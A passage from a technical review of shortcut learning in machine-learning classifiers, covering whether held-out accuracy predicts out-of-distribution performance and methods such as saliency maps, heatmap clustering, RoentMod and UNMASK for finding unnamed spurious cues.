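Choosing the settings was a serious problem throughout. With two validation pictures in a rare group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single picture moves the average of the four groups by 12.5 points. A search through many settings will probably find one that gets both pictures right by luck. For one CelebA dataset, the P-ClArC setting with the best validation score did not do best on the large test set. DomainBed had shown that validation data can come from the wrong distribution. In this study, the validation set contained the rare groups but was too small to guide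 the choice.

### Unlabeled and competing cues

All methods that rely on group labels require somebody to have identified the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the labels automatically by clustering heatmaps, the technique Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the padding around airplanes. They got usable labels for five of the nine datasets, almost always after sorting the clusters by hand. The labels were nearly perfect when the cue was background brightness, but when it was the watermark, only 6 of the 30 pictures they assigned to one rare group belonged there.

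The researchers had built each dataset around a single cue, but other cues got in by accident. They got no usable labels where the cue was a person's sex. The clusters often followed the color of the background behind the person, which apparently correlated with hair color by chance because of which pictures the researchers had selected. In the tissue slides, a few pictures with a black bar across them stood out more than the color cast did, and all of those happened to show healthy tissue.

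Garg and colleagues report that ExMap, which clusters heatmaps and needs no group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. This is close to the methods that use those labels. GEORGE, an older method that clusters the network's internal features, reached 76.2% and 53.7%.

Garg and colleagues' own method, neural classification trees, starts as Just Train Twice does, by separating the examples a model gets right from those it gets wrong. It sends the first group to an "easy" branch and the second to a "hard" branch, trains a separate output for each, and may then split them again. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. The method used no group labels, even for choosing the settings, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. It relies on the cue being easier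 to learn than the intended feature. If the rare examples are easy too, the model gets them right at once and they never reach the hard branch.

These successes come mostly from datasets in which researchers have known the main cue for years. Garg and colleagues also tested the methods on photographs of skin lesions, where colored patches appear mostly beside harmless lesions. For lesions without a patch, the AUC was 0.922 with ordinary training, 0.923 with group DRO and 0.924 with neural classification trees. We can't tell from these scores whether the patches did little to reduce performance under ordinary training or whether neither of the other methods removed their effect.

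No experiment in either 2026 study deliberately set two cues against each other. Multiple cues are a problem for methods that need group labels, because each added two-valued cue doubles the number of groups. With two possible answers, two such cues make eight groups, and ten make 2,048. If Waterbirds had a second cue that was also right 95% of the time, independently of the background, only about three of the 56 waterbirds on land would contradict both cues. Balancing the data for the background alone would leave the second cue as predictive as before, and a model could switch to it. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT against word overlap, it apparently made a similar switch, learning to reject passive sentences instead. In principle, CFKD can deal with several cues at once, because the generator alters whatever the model responds to, but Delzer and Bender did not test this.

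## Whether test scores predict performance elsewhere: evidence since 2019

Correcting a shortcut requires group labels, expert judgments or at least a suitable validation set. Developers could skip that work if the model with the best held-out score were also the best under new conditions. Since 2019, several large comparisons have found that it often is, although every model may lose substantial accuracy. Other studies have found cases where held-out scores don't predict performance elsewhere, or where models with higher scores tend to perform worse there. Below, "home score" means in-distribution accuracy and "outside score" means out-of-distribution accuracy.

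### Two rebuilt test sets

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures for almost a decade. They had often adjusted their models to do well on those pictures, which breaks a condition of the held-out guarantee. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured the effect in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets in the same way as the old ones. They drew new pictures from the original sources (the photo site Flickr, for ImageNet) and gave the label checkers the original instructions. The new sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

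| Test and model | Original test | New test | Rank on original test | Rank on new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
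| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Two formulas describe the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

The most recent and most accurate models lost the least accuracy on the new pictures, which is why both slopes are greater than 1. If years of adjustment had fitted the models to the old pictures, these models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that adjustment caused about the same loss in all the models, but they think accuracy fell because the new pictures were harder.

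They tested that idea on ImageNet by changing how they selected the pictures. At least ten paid workers judged whether each candidate picture belonged to its category. In the main new test set, workers had selected the pictures as often as those in the original. A second set used only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and a third used those selected most often. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. All three sets came from the same pool and had correct labels, so the selection method, which few people would think to report, changed accuracy by about 14 points.

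Selection frequency doesn't explain the whole drop, though. Workers had selected the pictures in the main new set slightly more often than the original ones (73% against 71%), yet the models did much worse on them. On CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on old and new pictures, even those that were hardest for the models.

This is good evidence that researchers had made real progress on photographs of this kind, but weaker evidence that their models avoided shortcuts. A new fish photograph from Flickr probably has the same sort of background as an old one, so a model that relied on backgrounds could have kept its rank.

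### Straight lines and the probit scale

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity under larger changes in the data. They evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbor methods to transformers, and plotted each model's score on the changed data against its score on the original test. In most comparisons, the points lay close to a straight line.

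They measured both scores on the probit scale, because a straight line between ordinary percentages can't hold everywhere. By the CIFAR-10 formula above, for example, a model that scored 43% on the original test would score 0% on the new one, although guessing gives 10%. The probit scale stretches percentages near 0% and 100%. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and the probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹(accuracy), is the z at which that share equals the accuracy. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1%, 2 for 97.7% and 3 for 99.9%, so moving from 84.1% to 97.7% counts as much as moving from 50% to 84.1%.

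The table gives R², the share of the variation in outside scores that the line accounts for.

| Home data | Outside data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures from ImageNet in the same categories | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
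| Camera traps, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, changing its settings or giving it more images of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. The satellite result is especially strong support for trusting scores on the original test set, because the images came from later years and each model was scored on the region where it did worst. Of the cases in the table, the camera traps show the clearest change in a known cue, the background, and their fit is noticeably looser.

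Recht and colleagues had suggested how such lines could arise, though only as an illustration. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a straight-line function of skill for any test set of this kind, so models' scores on two such sets also lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. For example, if σ is 1 in both sets and the second is harder by 0.5, every model's score drops by 0.5/√2 = 0.35 on the probit scale. A model that scored 84.1% on the first set scores about 74% on the second, and one that scored 97.7% scores about 95%.

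The explanation assumes that a single number describes how good a model is and that the same images are hard for every model. Shortcuts violate this assumption. An image of a waterbird on land is hard for a model that relies on the background and may be easy for one that doesn't, even if the second model scores lower on the original test.

Miller and colleagues also proved a version for linear classifiers with two possible answers. In their setup, the examples of each answer form a round cloud in d dimensions. Outside, the distance between the two cloud centers changes by a factor α, the spread changes by a factor γ, and the centers also move in a random direction. With high probability,

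Φ⁻¹(outside accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(home accuracy),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The proof requires the random direction to be independent of the model. In a space with many dimensions, such a direction almost certainly has little to do with the properties the model uses. A reversed cue is a different kind of change, since training may have made the model depend on exactly the property that reverses.

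### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Miller and colleagues also reported cases where home and outside scores did not follow a line. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. Models must decide whether a small patch of a slide contains tumor tissue, and the outside test uses slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with a home score of 95%, outside scores ranged from about 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 95%.

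The variation remained after averaging each model's scores over ten training runs, so it wasn't just luck in single runs. Varying the training pictures reduced it but didn't eliminate it. A developer who knew only the home test scores would have had no basis for choosing among these models.

Artificial noise gave a less extreme exception. R² was only 0.44 when the team added independent random noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 pictures, but 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the pictures. This agrees with their theory that the line breaks down if the shift changes the shape of the clouds and not only their size. However, the theory does not explain the tissue slides.

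### Equal scores, different models

The tissue slides are an example of underspecification, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues define it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, so the home test can't show whether a given model is sound or faulty. In the 95/90 example, by contrast, a model clearly scores better on the home test by using the cue, so every well-trained model should have the same fault. The team calls that a structural failure.

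To look for the problem, the team trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet's own test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary test images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on images with any kind of damage.

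The seed had little effect on accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. The networks averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But networks with similar accuracy on an outside test can still make very different mistakes. On average, two of these networks gave different answers to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures in the same categories.

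D'Amour and colleagues found comparable effects in other fields:

- Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, but a statistical test indicated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference.
- A hundred BERT models rated how similar two sentences are. Their ratings agreed about equally well with people's (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the team also measured how far each model linked jobs to women or men, for instance by comparing "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking". The correlation between those links and the real share of women in each job ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.
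- A thousand linear models predicted eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants occur together, so the team could swap one for another with little effect on accuracy among the British people in the training population. The models' ranking on that population had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people of other backgrounds.

The genetic example involves no neural network, so underspecification is not limited to deep learning. The BERT evidence concerns a shortcut directly, because the models differed widely in how much they used the link between job and sex, and this difference did not show in their test scores.

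These results conflict less with the straight lines than they may seem to. R² compares the scatter around a line with the total spread of the models, and Recht and colleagues' ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy. An R² of 0.996 leaves 0.4% of the variation unexplained. If a group of models had the same scatter but one tenth of the full spread, R² within the group would be about 0.71. With one hundredth of the spread, it would be about 0.02. A home score can therefore reliably distinguish AlexNet from a modern network but be useless for choosing among fifty networks that differ by a tenth of a point.

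### Higher scores with worse outside performance

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, asked whether a higher score on data like the training data can go with a lower score on data from elsewhere. In plots of one score against the other, an earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found rising, vertical and flat lines, as well as shapeless clouds, but never a falling line.

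Teney and colleagues returned to the tissue slides with ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, home and outside scores moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. The differences in home score were very small, so the team also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These layers had a much wider range of home scores, and their outside accuracy rose with home accuracy up to a point, then fell.

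When the team plotted all ten networks together, using only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical line instead of a falling one. The earlier study could have missed falling lines in the same way, by comparing different networks at a single stage of training.

The clearest evidence on the tissue slides comes from models that few developers would train, because the penalty was designed to make them differ. But the team also found, without using the penalty, that outside scores fell as home scores rose in four of five further datasets, though the strength of the pattern varied. On Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers, the home score and the outside score often peaked at different stages of training, so stopping when the home score peaks would often miss the model that performs best elsewhere.

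Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, found a curve where others had found a line. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, in which most of the training examples came from a majority group and the rest from a minority group. If M is a model's accuracy on the majority and m its accuracy on the minority, a typical setup has

home accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m

outside accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m.

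Suppose a change to the model raises M by one point and lowers m by k points. The home score rises if k is less than 9, but the outside score falls if k is greater than 1. When k is between 1 and 9, the developer sees an improvement even though the model has become worse for users elsewhere.

When the team plotted each model's minority score against its majority score, the points formed a crescent. Strengthening the spurious correlation in the training data made the crescent more curved, and along part of it, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. Since the team controlled the strength of the correlation, this is good evidence that spurious features can make the relationship between the two scores nonlinear.

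Mislabeled data can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a cue for the label. With correct labels, home and outside scores rose together despite the cue. They then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that memorized all the wrong labels, those with higher home scores had lower outside scores. Among networks that did not memorize them all, the relationship was still positive but weaker. The relationship also reversed on Colored MNIST at high noise levels.

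The team argues that a model can fit a wrong label only by giving weight to features unrelated to the answer. These weights do little harm on data from the same source as the training data, but they cause errors when the irrelevant features change. In a simulation with a linear model and noisy labels, more training data raised the score on data from the same source and lowered it on data from elsewhere, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. Few datasets have as many wrong labels as the one in the satellite experiment, so that experiment shows that the reversal can happen but not how common it is.

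### One calculation for lines, scatter and reversals

A small model can produce all of these patterns. Suppose that a classifier follows a cue on a share w of inputs and uses an intended feature with accuracy r on the rest. At home, the cue is right 95% of the time. Outside, it reverses and is right 5% of the time, while the intended feature works as before. If the classifier's choice between them doesn't depend on whether the cue is right, then

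home accuracy = 0.95w + r(1 − w)

outside accuracy = 0.05w + r(1 − w) = home accuracy − 0.9w.

| What differs between models | Home accuracy | Outside accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| r rises from 0.6 to 0.9, with w = 0.5 | 77.5% to 92.5% | 32.5% to 47.5% |
| w rises from 0 to 1, with r = 0.9 | 90% to 95% | 90% to 5% |
| w rises from 0 to 0.5, with r = 0.95 | stays at 95% | 95% to 50% |

Models that differ mainly in how well they use the intended feature lie on a rising line, so the home score ranks them correctly even though they all lose 45 points outside. If they differ mainly in how much they rely on the cue, the line falls steeply, and each point gained at home comes with a loss of 17 points outside. In the last row, the intended feature is as accurate as the cue, so the home test gives no information about w. The resulting range matches that of the tissue slides, but this doesn't prove that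 a reversed cue caused that result.

Models can therefore fall on a straight line with a large drop even when they rely heavily on a shortcut, provided that they all rely on it to about the same extent. That is plausible when researchers train many similar networks on the same data. On ImageNet, more accurate models may even rely less on backgrounds, since Xiao and colleagues found that mismatched backgrounds misled them less. Falling lines are more likely where models differ mostly in seed or training time, because they then use the intended feature about equally well.

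### Failing groups inside a pooled test set

A rising line for a whole test set doesn't guarantee a rising line for every part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find the parts where it fails:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same home data.
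2. Record which outside examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with the home score.
4. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subset in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Outside test data | Examples | Largest subset with a falling line |
|---|---|---|
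| Chest X-rays from another collection | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Tissue slides, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Photographs from LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camera traps, a new place | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 in the subset. A subset with 77% of the images can go against the overall trend if the models' accuracies differ more on the other 23%. For example, if a better home score went with a loss of 2 points on the subset and a gain of 20 points on the rest, overall accuracy would still rise by about 3 points.

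The pattern reappeared in separate models, and it persisted when the two sets of models had entirely different designs, although its strength changed. A search through enough examples will find almost any pattern, but one found by chance should not reappear in separate models, so chance is a much less likely explanation. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subsets found by the search were not just collections of hard or mislabeled cases.

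The evidence that shortcuts caused these failures is less complete. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a "pleural other" label, which concerns the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set. That difference is too small to identify a cue. Automatically written descriptions of the photograph subsets, such as "extreme weather conditions", were inconsistent. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the published abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of pooling, and the experiments support that claim well.

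Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions that a test must meet to reveal whether a model relies on spurious features. Under those conditions, home and outside scores should not have a strong positive correlation. Most popular tests do show one, so the team concludes that they are unsuitable for judging methods that remove shortcuts. This could explain why ordinary training did so well in DomainBed. But the home score is still a sensible way for developers to choose a model that will be used in conditions like those in the popular tests.

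### Predicting the ranking and predicting the drop

Choosing the best of several models requires only their ranking, but deciding whether that model is good enough to use requires its actual accuracy, which is harder to predict. In Recht and colleagues' study, models ranked almost the same on the old and new ImageNet tests, but no one could have predicted from the old scores that accuracy would drop by 11 points rather than 3. Drawing Miller and colleagues' line for a new place requires first testing several models on labeled data from there.

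In the w and r calculation, if the cue is right in a share q of outside cases, accuracy drops by (0.95 − q)w. Someone who has identified the cue can estimate w from the original test data, because under the same assumptions w equals the accuracy on examples where the cue matches the answer minus the accuracy on examples where it doesn't. No test on the original data can measure q, because it depends on the outside cases.

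Many researchers have tried to predict outside performance from unlabeled data. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 outside test sets, using 1,444 trained models. Two of the better methods work as follows:

- The confidence method finds a threshold such that the share of home examples above it equals the model's home accuracy. The share of outside examples above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy.
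- The agreement method uses how often different models give the same answer, because agreement between models often follows a line much like the one for accuracy.

The table shows the correlation between the predicted and the true ranking of the models, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is the reverse order. For the last three rows, the outside test contained only the group models usually do worst on.

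| Outside test | Confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| The new ImageNet test | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Camera traps in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Women with disease in CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

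The methods worked best where the home score is already a good guide and worst on the tests with a known spurious feature. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence caused the poor results. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may label a blond man as not blond with high confidence, so the confidence method counts the mistake as a correct answer. Agreement has a similar weakness, because two models that share a shortcut will give the same wrong answer. Liang and colleagues found that agreement-based predictions were too high when the training data contained spurious correlations.

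Some of the failures may have occurred simply because every example in the test had the same correct answer. One method compares the mix of answers a model gives on new data with the mix of correct answers in the original data, and its correlation for blond men was −0.92. Everyone in that test is blond, so a perfect model would answer "blond" every time. The method would rate that model poorly because most people in the original data are not blond. To check whether this explained all the failures, the team took five methods that don't need a mix of answers and tested them on seven categories of ordinary objects, one category at a time. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so spurious features remain the likelier explanation for those five methods' failures.

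Yu and colleagues scored the methods on how well they ranked models, because few of the methods estimate accuracy itself. Even a correlation of 1 would mean only that a method had put the models in the right order.

A labeled validation set can also become less useful for choosing a model if the labels describe the wrong groups. On follicle images, Delzer and Bender found that when the group labels were correct, the model with the best validation score also did best on the test set, although other models with similar validation scores had noticeably different test results. When the group labels were generated automatically, validation scores were no longer related to test results, and choosing a model by validation score was little better than choosing at random.

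When labeled examples from the new place are available, testing the model on them is the most dependable approach. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen cases estimates the model's accuracy there to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, without any assumption about lines or cues. With 200 cases the margin is 9.6 points, still small enough to detect the worst failures on the tissue slides.

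## Finding cues that nobody has named, 2016 to 2026

Testing a model on labeled cases from a new hospital measures how much accuracy it loses there, but doesn't identify the cue responsible. In most of the experiments described so far, someone first suspected a cue, such as the copyright tag or the chest drains, and then built a test for it. Partial-input tests don't require a suspected cue, but they only work when an input has separable parts. Since 2016, researchers have developed several ways to look for cues that nobody has thought of.

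### Marking what moved a prediction

The heatmap that exposed the horse tag was a saliency map, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the model's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If f(x) is the model's score for "wolf" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's value on the map is

sᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. These maps tend to be speckled, so a method called SmoothGrad averages them over many noisy copies of the picture. The gradient describes only tiny changes, which can mislead. If snow has already made a model certain of its answer, slightly brighter snow hardly changes the score, and the map may be nearly blank there.

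LIME makes larger changes. It divides a photograph into patches, hides random combinations of them, records the model's score each time, and fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k,

where zⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The patches with the largest weights make up the explanation. For text, LIME hides words instead of patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested LIME on a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies with 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It answered "wolf" for almost any picture with snow or a light area at the bottom. The team showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Two were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky in snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and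 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

This was an easy case. Snow is familiar and has a name, both mistakes pointed to it, and 12 students had thought of it without help. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same ten pictures twice.

The team's other example used cues that nobody had planted. A classifier that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity scored 94.0% on its held-out test but 57.3% on websites about the same subjects, because it relied on message headers and authors' names. A second version, trained after the team had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on the held-out test and 69.0% on the websites. Online workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers, and most correctly picked the second as better for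 real use. In another experiment, workers deleted words that seemed unrelated to religion. Three rounds of deletion, each taking under four minutes, improved the first classifier's accuracy on the websites, which the workers had never seen. The workers didn't need to know the cues in advance because they could judge which words were related to religion.

### Clustering the maps

A map explains one prediction, and nobody can study thousands of them. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, is the clustering method with which Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their network recognized some airplanes by the padding around them. It works as follows:

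1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in a category.
2. Add up neighboring values to shrink each heatmap to a coarse grid, so that small differences in position matter less.
3. Measure the similarity of every pair of heatmaps and link the similar ones.
4. Find clusters with many links inside them and few links to the rest.
5. Look at the pictures in each cluster to work out what they have in common.

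Delzer and Bender illustrate the result with handwritten zeros, half of them red and half white. The heatmaps fall into two clusters, one where the model used the color and one where it used the shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted the method to large datasets by plotting the heatmaps as points on a plane, where a person can spot unusual groups.

Clustering works best when a model uses a cue on some pictures of a category but not on others. The horse tag was a good case because most horse pictures lacked it. If every horse picture had carried the tag, the heatmaps would all have looked alike and no separate cluster would have formed. If only three had carried it, the cluster might have been too small to notice. In the last step, a person also has to recognize the cue. Even Delzer and Bender, who knew the cues, could not always isolate them this way. Finding no suspicious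 cluster is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

### Planted cues and uninformed observers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people find a cue they don't know to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to every training picture in one category: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added it to pictures that the model had placed in other categories and counted how many moved to the cue's category. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% moved and "normal" if fewer than 10% moved for every cue.

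They then compared saliency maps in three ways:

- For pictures with the cue, they compared the spurious model's map with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A close match means that the method works for someone who already suspects the cue.
- For pictures without the cue, they compared the spurious model's map with the normal model's. If the two look alike, nothing in the map would warn an observer.
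- For pictures with the cue, they compared the two models' maps again. If they look alike, the method may accuse a normal model of using a cue that it ignores.

The maps showed the tag and the stripes to someone who already knew about them, but worked less well for the blur. On pictures without the cue, no method reliably distinguished a model that relied on it from a normal one. The maps also wrongly marked the cue in models that did not rely on it.

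The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced each answer, and some saw scores for how much the model relied on particular concepts, such as stripes. A control group saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people detect the bad models unless the team had warned them about possible cues. Even then, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible cues.

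The comparison on pictures without the cue is a severe test, because a saliency map cannot mark a tag that isn't there. An auditor who looks at the training data may well find tagged pictures. The experiment with people is more worrying, because warned participants also did badly with saliency maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect them. But a person may not notice measurable differences between the explanations for a good model and a bad one, and an auditor normally has no clean copy of the model to compare it with.

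### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Changing an input and checking whether the model's answer changes gives more direct evidence, as when DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers between X-rays. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of edit to study a shortcut in which a model raises its estimate for one disease because the X-ray shows another. This can happen because many models are built to detect a dozen or more findings at once, and sick patients often have several.

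RoentMod edits a real chest X-ray to show a disease named in a text prompt. It compresses the picture, and an image generator trained on chest X-rays then redraws it while keeping the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists who didn't know the prompts made 800 assessments of edited X-rays and judged 93% realistic. The requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of cases for six diseases. It appeared in 76% of cases for emphysema and 70% for small lung nodules, so the team dropped both.

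The team then took X-rays without any finding, added one disease to each, and measured how a model's estimates for the other diseases changed. They report the change in percentile, which is the picture's rank among all pictures. Every model tested changed its estimates for diseases the team had not meant to add. The least affected, Ark+, still raised its estimates for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points when the team added a lung mass.

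Some of these changes may not reflect shortcuts, because the edits sometimes added a disease that nobody requested. An enlarged heart appeared unrequested in 35% to 50% of edits for most other diseases, and in 92% of edits for edema, which is fluid in the lungs. A model that reports an enlarged heart in such a picture may be right. The team reports median changes. An extra finding in a third of the pictures would move the median only a little, but one in half or more could move it a lot. Hernias were not a common side effect of editing, so a higher estimate for a hernia after an edit for edema is harder to explain this way. For one model, saliency maps also showed that it was reacting to the added disease and not to the area where the other disease would be.

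Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on real NIH X-rays and edited versions of them. The table compares the new model's AUCs with those of a published model trained only on the real X-rays. PadChest is a collection of X-rays from a different source.

| Finding | NIH, real only | NIH, with edits | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
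| Edema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The new model reacted much less to unrelated diseases, but its gains in AUC do not clearly show that the edits removed a shortcut. Removing a shortcut that fails elsewhere should help most on outside data, yet most of the gains were larger on data from the same source as the training data. The edits may have helped partly by supplying more examples of rare findings. Because each edit added only one disease, they also made the new model tend to underestimate a finding when another was present.

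If a model passed this test, we could conclude that it doesn't confuse these six diseases with one another. The edits don't change the scanner, the hospital or the side marker, so the model could still depend on any of those.

### Proposing patterns in text and removing them

RoentMod's users choose the cue by writing the prompt. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, also automate the choice for models that classify text. Their procedure has five main steps:

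1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One pattern, for example, might be that the second sentence contains a negation.
2. The code runs on a larger set of examples. A pattern survives if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. For each surviving pattern, the procedure looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong answer. If the classifier gives that wrong answer unusually often, the pattern goes on to the next step.
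4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly and by more than 3 percentage points on average, the pattern counts as a cue that the classifier uses.

On MultiNLI, the procedure selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had found by hand. Removing the patterns confirmed that BERT depended on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT with more pre-training, depended on six. One rejected pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither classifier depended on it, so a strong correlation in the data does not show that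 a particular model has learned to use it.

Ravuru and Srivastava checked for false alarms with movie reviews, where the strongest patterns are words of praise or complaint, which are legitimate cues for the task. They could test 13 of these patterns on BERT, and the procedure flagged none. If the tests were independent, this result would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

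Errors in the rewriting can also inflate the measured effects. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the right answer. If the other six changed it and the classifier correctly followed the change, they alone could lower the average probability by up to 6 points, twice the threshold. An effect of 15 points is too large for such errors to explain fully, but they may account for an effect of 4 points. When a text contained several patterns, the procedure removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each.

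In a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, mentions of particular groups of people are a known cue, and the dataset records eight such groups. UNMASK found six of them without using those records, but missed "male" and "female". A search limited to single words found none of the eight, because all ten words it returned were insults. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups of comments defined by UNMASK's patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% an earlier study reached with hand-made labels.

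### Checking the data before training

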